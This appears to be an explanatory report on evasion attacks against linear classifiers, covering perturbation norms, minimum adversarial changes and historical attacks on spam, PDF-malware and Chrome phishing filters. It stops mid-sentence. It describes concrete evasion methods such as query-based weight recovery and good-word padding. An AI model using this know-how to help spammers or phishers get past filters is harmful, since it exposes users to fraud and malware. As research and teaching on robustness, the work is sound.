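# Adversarial examples against linear classifiers and the definition and minimisation of adversarial risk

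## What is an evasion attack, and what does the standard model assume?

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories, such as email into spam and legitimate mail. Developers train it on examples whose category they know, then run it on inputs whose category nobody has checked. In an evasion attack, the attacker alters one of these later inputs, often only slightly, so that the trained classifier puts it in the wrong category. The attacker does not change the classifier itself. Researchers call the altered input an adversarial example.

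The best-known adversarial examples are photographs that deep neural networks misclassify after changes people don't notice. *Wild Patterns*, Biggio and Roli's 2018 history of the field, traces the problem further back, to 2004 and the linear classifiers in spam filters. Linear classifiers are still worth studying because the best attack on one has an exact formula, whereas researchers usually have to search for the best attack on a deep network.

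### Linear classifiers

A linear classifier multiplies each feature of an input by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. In a spam filter, the features can be the counts of each of the d words in a vocabulary. If x is the list of counts, w the list of weights and b a constant offset, the score is w·x + b = w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d + b. The filter labels a message as spam (y = +1) if the score is positive and as legitimate (y = −1) if it is negative.

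A toy spam filter might count only two words. "Prize" has weight 3, "meeting" has weight −4, and the offset is −1. An email with two occurrences of "prize" and none of "meeting" scores 3·2 − 4·0 − 1 = 5, so the filter blocks it. An email with one of each scores −2 and reaches the inbox. The points that score exactly zero form a line when the filter counts two words, a plane when it counts three, and a hyperplane when it counts more. The filter blocks every email on the positive side of this boundary.

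The margin of an example is y(w·x + b), the score multiplied by the true label. It is positive when the prediction is right. If the email with two "prizes" is spam, its margin is 5. Doubling w and b doubles every margin without changing any prediction, so we divide the margin by a norm of w, a measure of its length, to get a distance. The Euclidean norm of (3, −4) is 5, so the email lies 5/5 = 1 unit from the hyperplane. Textbooks on support vector machines also use "margin" for the smallest such distance in a data set, as NYU's *Linear Separators* does.

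Several familiar methods produce classifiers of this form. Logistic regression and the linear support vector machine choose w and b by minimising a penalty on the training examples. Naive Bayes is also linear once logarithms turn its product of word probabilities into a sum. Stanford NLP's *Linear versus nonlinear classifiers* shows that a word's weight is the log of the ratio of its frequency in one class to its frequency in the other, and the offset is the log ratio of the classes' own frequencies. A word four times as common in spam as in legitimate mail therefore gets weight log 4, about 1.39.

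The same Stanford page lists weights for a classifier that picks out news stories about interest rates. "Rate" has weight 0.67, "discount" 0.46, "dlrs" (dollars) −0.71 and "world" −0.35. A document made of those four words scores 0.07, just enough to be included. The example was not designed to illustrate an attack, but it shows that a small change can reverse some decisions. Adding the word "group" once, with its weight of −0.24, would exclude the document.

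### Losses and risk

Training needs a loss, a number that measures how bad a prediction is. For a linear classifier each of the usual losses depends only on the margin m:

- The 0-1 loss is 1 if m ≤ 0 and 0 otherwise. It simply counts mistakes.
- The hinge loss, used in support vector machines, is max(0, 1 − m).
- The logistic loss, used in logistic regression, is log(1 + e^(−m)).

People care about the 0-1 loss, but it is flat except for a jump at zero, so a training algorithm can't use its slope to decide how to adjust the weights. The hinge and logistic losses are convex surrogates for it. They also penalise correct predictions that have small margins. For a correct prediction with margin 0.5, the 0-1 loss is 0, the hinge loss is 0.5 and the logistic loss is about 0.47.

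The standard risk, or expected risk, is the average loss over the whole distribution from which inputs come. No one can compute it without knowing that distribution, so training minimises the empirical risk, the average loss over n training examples. *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*, lecture notes by Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018), points out that neither quantity accounts for an adversary. A model that does well on typical inputs has met the goal its developers set, and they should not be surprised when it fails on inputs that someone picked to defeat it. Adversarial risk replaces the loss at each input with the largest loss the attacker can cause at any nearby input.

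### Evasion and poisoning

The usual reference for official definitions is the taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). *Adversarial Machine Learning*, its 2025 edition (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues), sorts attacks by the stage at which they occur. An evasion attack occurs during deployment and produces adversarial examples, which the glossary defines as modified testing samples that make a model misclassify or misbehave. A poisoning attack occurs during training, when the attacker inserts or alters training data or tampers with the model's parameters.

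In an evasion attack, the attacker changes the input to a trained model, as when a spammer rewords a message to get past a finished filter. In a poisoning attack, the attacker corrupts the training data. For example, a spammer might send thousands of junk emails full of the word "meeting", hoping that the next version of the filter will learn to block office mail. A backdoor attack requires access to both the training data and the input, because the attacker plants a pattern in the data and later adds the same pattern to an input to trigger the error. The rest of this report covers only evasion, with w and b fixed before the attacker acts.

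### The assumptions of the standard model

Most theory about evasion relies on one idealised attacker:

1. The attacker knows the model completely. For a linear classifier that means w and b.
2. The attacker acts after training and cannot touch the training data, the training procedure or the parameters.
3. The attacker picks a change δ for each input separately, and the classifier receives x + δ.
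4. The change lies in a perturbation ball, ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, whose norm and budget ε the analyst fixes in advance.
5. The true label of x + δ is still y.

The usual starting point is still the white-box model, in which the attacker has full knowledge of the classifier. Jung and Szyller (2026) adopt it as the established model in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*. Their attacker also knows the loss function, the gradients and any defence in place.

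Full knowledge is a generous assumption, as Vassilev and colleagues acknowledge. They contrast it with black-box attacks, where the attacker can at most submit queries and see the answers, and with grey-box attacks, which fall in between. Researchers assume full knowledge to test a system against the worst case. Keeping the weights secret also protects a system less than one might hope. Biggio and Roli explain that an attacker who lacks them can collect similar data, train a substitute classifier and attack that instead.

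Testing a classifier against a weak attack can make it seem more secure than it is. In 2013 Šrndić and Laskov built a detector for malicious PDF files and reported that their most aggressive evasion strategy worked on only 0.025% of malicious examples against a nonlinear support vector machine. They attributed this low rate to the model's nonlinearity. But their attack was suited to linear classifiers, and an attack that followed the nonlinear model's gradient later evaded such detectors too.

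The third assumption makes the attacker stronger than some real ones. The standard attacker tailors the change to each input, whereas an attacker with a universal perturbation uses the same change for most images. The model also lets the attacker alter every input, including legitimate email, although a spammer has no interest in making it look like spam.

The fifth assumption does not follow from the fourth. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026), a monograph on deep learning theory, defines an adversarial example as any point within distance ε of the original input whose predicted class differs from that input's label, y. This definition assumes that y is still correct, which is generally true for small ε. But an attacker allowed two word changes can delete both "prizes" from the toy email. What remains may no longer be spam, in which case the filter would be right to let it through.

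### What the balls look like

The choice of norm decides which changes count as small. For a change (δ₁, δ₂) to two features, the three usual norms give three shapes:

| Norm | What must not exceed ε | Shape in two dimensions | Farthest point on the diagonal |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | the sum of the absolute changes | diamond with corners on the axes | (0.5ε, 0.5ε) |
| ℓ2 | the square root of the sum of squared changes | disc | (0.71ε, 0.71ε) |
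| ℓ∞ | the largest absolute change | square with sides parallel to the axes | (ε, ε) |

All three balls extend ε along each axis, but they differ in how much they let the attacker change several features at once, and this difference grows with dimension. For an image of 28 by 28 pixels, a corner of the ℓ∞ ball is a Euclidean distance of 28ε from the centre. A budget of 0.1 therefore allows a change of Euclidean length up to 2.8 under the ℓ∞ norm, but only 0.1 under the ℓ2 norm.

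For an image, an ℓ∞ budget lets every pixel change slightly. Jung and Szyller use a limit of 8/255, or eight steps on the usual 0–255 brightness scale. An ℓ2 budget limits the total Euclidean change and also tends to produce faint changes spread over the picture. An ℓ1 budget tends to produce large changes to a few pixels, which Biggio and Roli compare to salt-and-pepper noise.

For an email, the ℓ1 norm is the easiest to interpret, since it counts the words that the spammer inserts or deletes. An ℓ∞ budget of 1 would let the spammer add one extra copy of every innocent word in the dictionary, which is a large edit. The ℓ2 norm has no plain meaning for text. All three balls include points with fractional or negative word counts, which no real email can have.

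A classifier that is robust under one norm may not be robust under another. *Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems* (2026), a study of classifiers that read ballots, treats this as well established for defences tested only against ℓ∞ attacks. A claim of robustness is therefore incomplete unless it specifies both the norm and ε.

### The dual norm

A change δ to the input affects a linear classifier only by adding w·δ to its score, so the attacker's power depends on how large w·δ can get inside the ball. The dual norm of w, written ‖w‖_*, is the largest value of w·δ over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ 1, so an attacker with budget ε can raise the score by up to ε‖w‖_*. Because the ball is symmetric, the attacker can lower the score by just as much.

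With the toy weights w = (3, −4):

- Under an ℓ∞ budget of 1, both features can move a full unit. The best choice is δ = (1, −1), which gives 3 + 4 = 7. That is the ℓ1 norm of w.
- Under an ℓ2 budget of 1, the best direction is that of w itself. The change (0.6, −0.8) gives 1.8 + 3.2 = 5, the ℓ2 norm of w.
- Under an ℓ1 budget of 1, there is one unit to spend in total, and it does most on the feature with the largest weight. The change (0, −1) gives 4, the ℓ∞ norm of w.

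Zhao derives the general rule from Hölder's inequality: the dual of ℓp is ℓq, where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

A spammer wants the score to fall, so the signs reverse. Here is what each attacker can do, with ε = 1, to the email that contains "prize" twice and has margin 5:

| Attack norm | Most damaging change | New margin | Hinge loss | Logistic loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | add one "meeting" | 5 − 4 = 1 | 0 | 0.31 |
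| ℓ2 | remove 0.6 of a "prize", add 0.8 of a "meeting" | 5 − 5 = 0 | 1 | 0.69 |
| ℓ∞ | remove one "prize", add one "meeting" | 5 − 7 = −2 | 3 | 2.13 |

The filter still catches the email under ℓ1. Under ℓ2 the email lands exactly on the hyperplane, and under ℓ∞ it gets through.

### Two forms of the attacker's problem

The table shows how much damage an attacker can do within a given budget ε, by maximising the loss at x + δ subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε. An attacker can instead look for the smallest change that succeeds, minimising ‖δ‖ subject to a wrong prediction. Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, call these fixed-budget and minimum-norm attacks. (Their attacker minimises the loss instead, because they define it to be low when the attack works.) In the toy example under ℓ1, each added "meeting" lowers the score by 4, so the email reaches the hyperplane after 1.25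 of them, and a spammer who can add only whole words needs two.

For a single input the two forms agree, since a budget of ε is enough exactly when the smallest successful change is no larger than ε. The minimum-norm form gives more information. *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (2021) points out that knowing the smallest successful change for every test input gives the accuracy under attack for any budget, even one chosen afterwards. When accuracy is plotted against ε, the curves of two classifiers can cross, so the classifier that is more accurate on unaltered inputs may be less accurate under attack.

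Adversarial risk uses the fixed-budget form, which is also closer to what many attackers want. Biggio and Roli say the main misconception about evasion is that adversarial examples must be minimally perturbed. A spammer gains nothing by stopping just past the hyperplane, and going further makes the email more likely to evade the filter if the spammer's estimate of the weights is slightly off.

For deep networks, both problems are hard to solve exactly. *AttackBench* (Cinà et al., 2024) points out that gradient descent cannot directly handle the minimum-norm problem's constraint, a wrong prediction, because it is not differentiable. The measured robustness therefore depends on how well the attack searches. *AttackBench* scored attacks by how close they came to the best result any tested attack had achieved, and one well-known attack got 90.9% in one software library and 26% in another on the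 same image data set. A developer who used the weaker version would have thought the network much safer than it was. With a linear classifier and a norm ball, a formula gives the attacker's best move, so the measurement does not depend on the quality of a search.

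## How were linear classifiers evaded in practice?

The standard model grew out of work on spam. By 2004 naive Bayes was the usual statistical spam filter, and spammers were padding their messages with words unrelated to the product. *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (Graham-Cumming, 2006) reports that companies selling other kinds of filter said the padding worked, while a maker of naive Bayes filters said it didn't. In 2002 Paul Graham, a programmer who had helped to popularise these filters, gave the best argument that it wouldn't work. To outweigh a word like "prize", a spammer needs words that are unusually common in the recipient's own mail, such as the names of friends or terms from work. These differ from person to person, and Graham thought spammers couldn't find them out.

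### Finding the good words

Graham-Cumming presented two attacks on POPFile, a naive Bayes filter he had worked on, at a spam conference at MIT in January 2004. In the first, he added random words to a short spam message, and only 0.04% of the altered messages got through. In the second, he also included a web bug, a remote image that lets the sender detect when someone has opened the message. He used this feedback to train a second naive Bayes filter on the random words in the messages that got through. After sending 10,000 messages to a single user, he had a small set of words that could get a spam message past the first filter. He called this attack impractical, and a user can stop it by turning off remote images.

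A spammer may not need the 10,000 messages. In a mailing-list exchange a few weeks later, a programmer suggested taking words from web pages and posts that mention the victim's email address. Graham-Cumming (2004), in *spam classification breaker*, replied that he had tried this and that it worked less well than feedback, but that around 40% of the uncommon words he found near his own address were "pure ham" (ham is slang for legitimate mail). Graham's argument was weaker than it looked, because people post their friends' names and the vocabulary of their work online.

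In the same message, Graham-Cumming blamed the filters for naively accepting an innocent word wherever it appears. They do this because the score w·x + b is linear, so "meeting" lowers it by the same amount in a sentence about a meeting as in a block of gibberish at the bottom of an advertisement.

The number of words a spammer must add to evade a filter depends on the filter and on which words are added. Wittel and Wu, in *On Attacking Statistical Spam Filters* (2004), padded one short spam message in thousands of ways and tested the results on two real filters. SpamBayes passed none of 1,000 variants as legitimate when they were padded with 100 random dictionary words, but passed 943 when they were padded with 100 common English words. CRM114 let nothing through, even with 400 added words. Critics objected that this one message had very little header information, which real filters rely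 on heavily.

### A game with costs

Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, turned this contest into a game between a classifier and an adversary. The adversary may alter malicious messages before the classifier sees them, but cannot touch legitimate ones. Each side has its own costs and rewards:

- The adversary pays a price for each feature it changes, which can depend on the old and new values, and earns a fixed amount when a malicious message gets through.
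- The classifier earns or loses an amount that depends on the label it assigns and the true label. Blocking a legitimate message costs far more than missing a spam. The classifier can also pay to measure a feature, although in spam filtering measurement is practically free.

Each side maximises its expected earnings. A spammer therefore does not disguise a message if the cheapest disguise that works would cost more than the message can earn, for instance by ruining the sales pitch.

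Game theorists would normally look for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither side gains by changing strategy alone. Dalvi and colleagues proved that one exists when every change either lowers the adversary's payoff by one unit or is impossible. But finding it requires knowing the probability of every possible message, and in the general game the best algorithms they knew took triply exponential time in the number of features. Dalvi and colleagues let the players take turns instead. The classifier trains naive Bayes as if nobody were attacking, the adversary finds its best response, and the classifier then finds its best response to that.

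For the adversary, linearity makes the problem easy to write down. Each possible change j has a cost c_j and lowers the score by a fixed gain g_j, whatever else the spammer changes. Let z_j be 1 if the spammer makes change j and 0 otherwise, and let the gap be the amount by which the message's score exceeds the filter's threshold. The cheapest disguise is the solution to

minimise Σ c_j z_j subject to Σ g_j z_j ≥ gap,

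with at most one new value for each feature. This is an integer program of the knapsack type, named after the problem of packing the most valuable load under a weight limit. Taking the best bargains first can fail. Suppose a spammer has to lower the score by 10 and can choose among three changes, one that lowers it by 9 for 3 units of cost and two that lower it by 5 for 2 units each. The first is the best bargain, but it falls just short, and topping it up brings the cost to 5. The other two together do the job for 4.

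The general problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. Dalvi and colleagues avoided this difficulty by rounding the gains to whole numbers. For each amount up to the gap, their algorithm finds the lowest-cost way to lower the score by that amount using only the first feature. It then uses those answers to solve the same problem with the first two features, and so on. Its running time is proportional to the gap times the total number of values the features can take. If the spammer can only add words and every word has the same cost, the spammer can add the word that lowers the score most, then the next, until the message passes.

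To counter the adversary, the classifier finds, for each incoming message, the spam messages that the adversary would have disguised as exactly this one and adds up their probabilities. It uses this sum instead of naive Bayes's estimate of how often spam looks like this, then picks the label with the higher expected utility.

The experiments tested both moves on Ling-Spam, which contains 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages sent to the list. The spammer gained 20 units for each spam message that got through, and lost 1 unit for each word added or replaced with a synonym and 0.1 for each character added. The table shows how many of the 481 spam messages each filter missed when blocking a legitimate message was penalised ten times as heavily as missing a spam message.

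| What the spammer could do | Missed by naive Bayes | Missed by the filter that expected the attack |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 94 | not applicable |
| add up to 20 words | 481 | 93 |
| add up to 200 characters | 477 | 94 |
| swap up to 20 words for synonyms | 408 | 164 |

Adding twenty words was enough to defeat naive Bayes completely, but the second filter countered the attack. In the two scenarios where the spammer only added text, the second filter blocked no legitimate messages, whereas naive Bayes had blocked two.

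This recovery depends on the spammer behaving exactly as the filter's design assumes. The design assumes that spammers will disguise their messages whenever a disguise is worthwhile, so the filter treats a message that looks like plain spam as probably legitimate. This improves its results on legitimate mail, but it would also let through real spam from a sender who hadn't bothered with a disguise. A spammer can also escape by adding a few more innocent words than necessary. The design assumes that spammers make no more changes than they need, so if the message would still pass with any one word removed, the filter doesn't treat it as disguised spam. It falls back on the naive Bayes estimate, which the extra words were chosen to fool.

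Dalvi and colleagues assumed that each side knows all the other's costs and rewards. They admitted that this is unlikely in practice, but thought each side could roughly estimate them.

They also simulated many rounds of the word-adding game, retraining the naive Bayes model after each one. The adversary-aware filter beat plain naive Bayes in every round, but its average earnings alternated between two values. Suppose "meeting" is one of the most innocent words in the first round. Spammers add it to everything, so in the next model's training data it appears in spam as well as in legitimate mail, and it no longer counts as innocent. Spammers then drop it for other words. In the training data for the model after that, "meeting" appears only in legitimate mail again, so its weight returns to where it started and the spammers go back to using it.

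### An attacker who can only ask

The adversary in this game knows every weight in the filter. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, called that assumption unrealistic. Their attacker knows only which features the filter uses, and has one message the filter blocks and one it lets through. The attacker can learn more only by sending test messages and seeing whether the filter blocks them, as a spammer could by opening an account with the email provider.

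This attacker has an ideal message, the one that would sell best, and each unit of change to feature i adds a penalty of a_i. The attacker tries to find a message that passes the filter with a total penalty close to the lowest possible, using a number of queries that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. This doesn't require reconstructing the whole filter.

If features can take any numerical value, the attacker can measure the weights one by one:

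1. Start with the blocked message and change its features one at a time to match the passing message. At some point the verdict flips, and the last feature changed must have a non-zero weight.
2. Vary that feature alone, halving the range each time, until the message sits almost exactly on the boundary. Then move it one unit away from the boundary along the same feature.
3. For each other feature, find how far it has to move to bring the message back to the boundary. The shorter the distance, the larger the weight.
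4. Return to the ideal message and change only the feature with the most weight per unit of cost, until the message passes.

In the toy filter, where "prize" has weight 3 and "meeting" −4, a step of one "prize" away from the boundary changes the score by 3, and a step of 0.75 "meeting" returns it to the boundary. The attacker correctly concludes that "meeting" has 1/0.75, or about 1.33, times the weight of "prize", with the opposite sign. Steps 2 to 4 are line searches, which need few queries because each query halves the range. Lowd and Meek proved that the method comes within any chosen percentage of the minimum cost.

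Many spam filters use Boolean features, which record only whether a word is present. With such features, even deciding whether a particular word can ever change the classification is NP-complete. But an attacker can find a message that passes the filter and is close to the spam they want to send without solving that problem. Suppose every added or removed word counts equally. The attacker starts with a legitimate message that passes and lists every change that separates it from the spam they want to send. They then undo any change, or replace any two changes with a single new one, as long as the message still passes. When neither step is possible, the message has at most twice as many changes as the minimum needed to pass.

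The proof rests on an averaging argument. Imagine that the attacker gets stuck at 21 changes although some other disguise needs only 10. The best of those 10 must do at least a tenth of the work of lowering the score. Undoing any one of the 21 would get the message blocked, so the remaining 20 don't quite do the whole job. Pair them off, and at least one of the ten pairs does less than a tenth of it. The attacker could have swapped that pair for the single better change, and so wasn't stuck after all. (Changes that appear in both disguises drop out of the comparison.)

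Lowd and Meek tried the Boolean attack on two filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages labelled by hand by their recipients. One filter used naive Bayes and the other used maximum entropy (logistic regression). Both used almost 290,000 features and were set strictly enough to block 10% of legitimate mail. The attacker could use only words from one of three lists: a 23,000-word English dictionary, the 1,000 most common English words in the training data, or 1,000 random English words that the filters used. The table gives medians over 1,000 runs for each combination of filter and word list, excluding runs that failed at the start.

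| Filter | Word list | Words changed | Cost relative to the cheapest disguise | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| naive Bayes | dictionary | 23 | 1.14 | 261,000 |
| maximum entropy | dictionary | 10 | 1.17 | 119,000 |
| naive Bayes | 1,000 common words | 34 | 1.11 | 25,000 |
| maximum entropy | 1,000 common words | 12 | 1.11 | 10,000 |
| naive Bayes | 1,000 random words | 31 | 1.12 | 23,000 |
| maximum entropy | 1,000 random words | 12 | 1.16 | 9,000 |

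No disguise changed more than 1.5 times the minimum number of words, well inside the guaranteed factor of 2. The maximum entropy filter was easier to evade because it had more large weights, so changing a well-chosen word shifted the score more. Biggio and Roli describe defences from before 2010 that counter this weakness by making the weights more even, which forces the spammer to change more words.

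These medians somewhat overstate the attacker's success. In 16.3% of the naive Bayes runs and 27.6% of the maximum entropy runs, the attacker never found a first word that could change the filter's classification. Lowd and Meek expected that a real spammer could usually fix this by editing the subject line or starting from a different pair of messages. Some naive Bayes runs also needed more than 700 word changes. A provider might well notice an account that receives 261,000 test messages, although smaller word lists cut the number of queries by a factor of ten or more and required only a few extra words.

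The algorithm in *Adversarial Learning* was designed to be simple to analyse, and a spammer who knows something about email can manage with far fewer queries. Its companion paper on the same data, *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, studies spammers who insert words typical of legitimate mail, which it describes as one of their most common techniques. As Graham-Cumming summarises its results, adding random words or merely common words failed against naive Bayes, but adding words more frequent in legitimate mail than in spam got messages through. Retraining the filter stopped all of these attacks. The theory in *Adversarial Learning* assumes that the filter stays fixed while the attacker probes it, so frequent retraining is an obstacle for the attacker.

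### From spam to malware and phishing

*Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2013) limits how far the altered input can be from the original, instead of assigning a penalty to each change. Within this maximum distance, d_max, the attacker makes the classifier's score as low as possible. Going well past the decision boundary means the evasion can still succeed if the defender moves the threshold slightly. The attack uses the gradient to find the direction in which the score falls fastest, and moves the input back within the limit whenever it goes beyond it. It therefore works on any classifier with a differentiable score, linear or not.

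A gradient-based attack was tested on classifiers that detect malicious PDF files by counting about 100 structural keywords. Removing content can corrupt a PDF, so the attacker could only add keywords, and the distance between the original and modified files was the number added. A linear support vector machine, with its threshold set to flag 0.5% of legitimate files, missed almost every malicious file after 5 to 10 additions. The gradient of a linear score is the weight vector w everywhere, so the attack kept adding the one keyword that counted most towards "legitimate". It would have moved on to the next keyword only when the count reached a cap of 100.

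An attacker who didn't know the weights did almost as well with a substitute classifier trained on just 100 files that the real classifier had labelled.

The plain attack worked less well against the nonlinear models. Neural networks resisted it because their scores are nearly flat far from the boundary, so the gradient gave no useful direction. When Biggio and colleagues added a term that pulls the altered file towards known legitimate files, evasion of these models became much more frequent. Against the linear model, the extra term only slowed the attack, because an attacker can evade a linear classifier without imitating legitimate inputs. In a separate demonstration with handwritten digits, Biggio and colleagues altered a "3" until a linear classifier confidently read it as a "7", although the picture barely resembled a 7.

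In *Cracking Classifiers for Evasion* (2016), Liang, Su and colleagues attacked the phishing filter in Google's Chrome browser, which then had over a billion users. The filter was a linear model, a logistic regression that added up the weights of some 2,000 rules about a page's address, structure and text. Because it ran on the user's computer, the researchers could study the program directly and recover most of the model. They altered 100 recent phishing pages, and the filter failed to flag any of them. Adding features typical of legitimate pages and removing suspicious ones both worked, and a few changes per page were usually enough. Chrome's separate blacklist of addresses would still have stopped phishing sites already on it, but the filter was meant to catch sites too new to be listed.

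### What the ball kept and what it dropped

The perturbation ball is close to earlier cost models. Lowd and Meek's cost, the sum of a_i times the absolute change in each feature i, is a weighted ℓ1 distance. Measuring each feature in units of cost gives feature i the weight w_i/a_i, and the messages within the spammer's cost limit then form an ordinary ℓ1 ball. The best feature to change is the one with the largest |w_i|/a_i. This maximum is the ℓ∞ norm of the rescaled weights, which is the dual norm for an ℓ1 attacker. The spammer in the Ling-Spam test who could add 20 words was also an ℓ1 attacker, with ε = 20 and only additions allowed.

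The ε-ball leaves out the attacker's motive. In the game of Dalvi and colleagues, a spammer will disguise a message more heavily if it is worth more. In the standard model, every input has the same ε, and the attacker can make only changes within that limit, all without penalty. Without rescaling, deleting the product's name also counts as the same size of change as deleting a filler word. The ball also can't express the rule that a PDF's keyword counts can only increase, or that a word can change only into one of its synonyms.

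The standard model lets the attacker alter legitimate inputs as well as malicious ones. With the 0-1 loss, adversarial risk also counts both kinds of error equally, whereas the early defenders considered blocking a legitimate message much worse than letting spam through.

In exchange, the defender no longer needs to know the spammer's costs or predict exactly what the spammer will do. The filter that did well on Ling-Spam was built to catch one kind of spammer, whose costs are known and who stops changing a message as soon as it passes. A classifier that is correct everywhere in the ball also catches a spammer who adds five more words than necessary or sends the message unaltered.

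## What is the smallest change that fools a linear classifier, and why can it be so small?

The size of the smallest change that makes a linear classifier misclassify an input is the input's margin divided by the dual norm of the weights. If this size is larger than ε, the classifier is correct everywhere in the ball of radius ε around the input. The formula also helps to explain why people often can't see the change.

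### The formula

Suppose the classifier gets x right, so that its margin m = y(w·x + b) is positive. After a change δ the margin is

y(w·(x + δ) + b) = m + y(w·δ).

By Hölder's inequality, no change in the ball can push the last term below −ε‖w‖_*. Under each of the three usual norms, one change reaches this limit. These are the general forms of the changes already worked out for the toy spam filter:

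- Under ℓ∞, δ = −yε sign(w), which moves every feature by ε.
- Under ℓ2, δ = −yε w/‖w‖₂, which moves the input straight towards the hyperplane.
- Under ℓ1, δ changes only the feature with the largest weight in absolute value, by the full ε.

The lowest margin in the ball is therefore m minus ε times the dual norm. The prediction counts as wrong once the margin reaches zero, which first happens at

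ε = |w·x + b| / ‖w‖_*

For the ℓ2 norm this is the familiar distance from a point to a plane. Zhao calls the general version a normalised margin.

In an example with three features, the weights are w = (2, −1, 0.5), the offset is b = −0.5, and the input x = (1, 0.5, 1) belongs to the positive class. Its score is 2 − 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.5 = 1.5. The dual norms of w are 3.5 for an ℓ∞ attacker, √5.25 ≈ 2.29 for an ℓ2 attacker and 2 for an ℓ1 attacker, so the thresholds are 1.5/3.5 ≈ 0.429, 1.5/2.29 ≈ 0.655 and 1.5/2 = 0.75. The table gives each attacker's change and its size in all three norms.

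| Attack norm | Smallest successful change | ℓ∞ size | ℓ2 size | ℓ1 size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | (−0.429, 0.429, −0.429) | **0.429** | 0.742 | 1.286 |
| ℓ2 | (−0.571, 0.286, −0.143) | 0.571 | **0.655** | 1.000 |
| ℓ1 | (−0.75, 0, 0) | 0.750 | 0.750 | **0.750** |

All three changes bring the score to exactly zero. Each is the smallest in its own norm (in bold) and larger than necessary in the other two. The thresholds are in different units, so the lower ℓ∞ number does not mean that an ℓ∞ attacker changed the input less. That attacker changed all three features, and by more in total than either of the others.

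A classifier is fragile when its weights are large compared with the scores they produce. Large weights alone don't make it fragile, because rescaling w and b by the same factor cancels out of the formula.

### More than two classes

A linear classifier for several classes has a weight vector w_k and an offset b_k for each class k, and predicts the class with the highest score. Suppose it predicts class c. A rival k catches up when its score equals that of c, and the gap between them, (w_c − w_k)·x + b_c − b_k, is itself a linear score. The two-class formula therefore gives the distance to each rival. To change the prediction, the attacker needs only one rival to catch up, so the smallest successful change is the minimum over all of them:

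min over k ≠ c of [(w_c − w_k)·x + b_c − b_k] / ‖w_c − w_k‖_*

The class that takes the smallest change to reach can have a lower score than the runner-up, because the distance to each class is its score gap divided by the dual norm of the weight difference. Suppose class A leads B by 1 point and C by 2, and the dual norm of the weight difference is 1 for B and 4 for C. B is then at distance 1 and C at distance 0.5, so the attacker should aim for C.

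An attacker who wants one particular wrong class has a harder task, because that class's score must exceed every other class's score. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, found that for deep networks, forcing a chosen wrong class required only slightly larger changes to an image than causing any misclassification, and that the difference shrank as image resolution rose.

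### Many small changes add up

If a linear classifier has 1,000 features, each with a weight of 0.01 or −0.01, an ℓ∞ attacker who moves every feature by ε in the harmful direction changes the score by 1,000 × 0.01ε = 10ε. Moving only one feature by ε would change the score by 0.01ε.

Random noise of the same strength changes the score far less. If each feature moves up or down by ε with equal probability, most of the effects cancel. The typical shift in the score is its standard deviation, 0.01ε × √1,000 ≈ 0.32ε, about a thirtieth of the shift an attacker achieves. With d features of equal weight, the attacker's effect grows in proportion to d and the effect of noise in proportion to √d. An attack with ε = 0.1 is enough to fool the classifier on an input with a score of 1, but random noise of that size typically moves the score by only 0.03, so a developer who tested the classifier with noise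 would think it very stable.

In *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) proved a version of this for Euclidean distance. They measured robustness to noise as the largest radius at which random changes of that length rarely flip the prediction, and showed that for a linear classifier this radius exceeds the distance to the hyperplane by a factor that grows as √d. They then trained a linear support vector machine to tell handwritten 4s from 5s, using images scaled to length 1. The smallest adversarial change had an average length of 0.08. Random changes had to reach length 0.97, about 12 times as long, before 1% of them flipped the prediction. For images of 784 pixels, their theorem puts this ratio between about 9 and 19.

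### Pockets or straight lines?

Few people had this arithmetic in mind when adversarial examples became famous. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues searched for the smallest change that would make a network assign a chosen wrong label to an image. Changes that were hard to see made AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, label ordinary photographs "ostrich". The search succeeded for every network and image they tried. Many of the altered images also fooled other networks, including some trained on different data.

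This was surprising because the networks did well on ordinary test images. Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples lie in low-probability "pockets", spread through the space of images like the rational numbers among the reals. A real number picked at random is almost never rational, but it has rational numbers as close to it as you like. In the same way, a test set might contain no adversarial examples even though every image in it is close to one.

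One of their own results fits badly with this picture. They attacked linear classifiers of handwritten digits as well as neural networks, and a linear classifier can't have pockets, because the inputs it assigns to a class form a single region with flat sides. Yet the most accurate linear classifier needed an average change per pixel of only 0.062, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.058 and 0.065 for two neural networks. Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 produced only 5% errors in the same linear classifier.

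Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed that neural networks are vulnerable because they are too linear. Digital images usually store brightness in 8 bits, which discards any difference smaller than 1/255 of the range, so a sensible classifier ought to ignore changes that small. But if a linear classifier has d weights of average size a, changing each pixel by ε can shift its score by εad, which grows with the number of pixels even if ε stays the same. They compared this to "accidental steganography", because a pattern too faint for people to see can decide the label if it lines up with the weights, even when the picture contains much stronger signals.

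A logistic regression that separates handwritten 3s from 7s in MNIST, a standard collection of digit images, had an error rate of 1.6% on unaltered images. The optimal ℓ∞ attack with ε = 0.25 raised it to 99%.

A shift of 0.25 is a quarter of the brightness range and is plainly visible. Goodfellow and colleagues defended the choice by arguing that MNIST pixels are almost all black or white, so people can still read the digits. The experiment shows that a linear model with good accuracy can fail almost completely under attack, but it doesn't show that deep networks fail for the same reason.

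For that, they needed an attack that would work on a network only if the network behaved roughly like a linear function. Their fast gradient sign method takes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which gives the slope in each pixel, and moves every pixel by ε in the direction that raises the loss:

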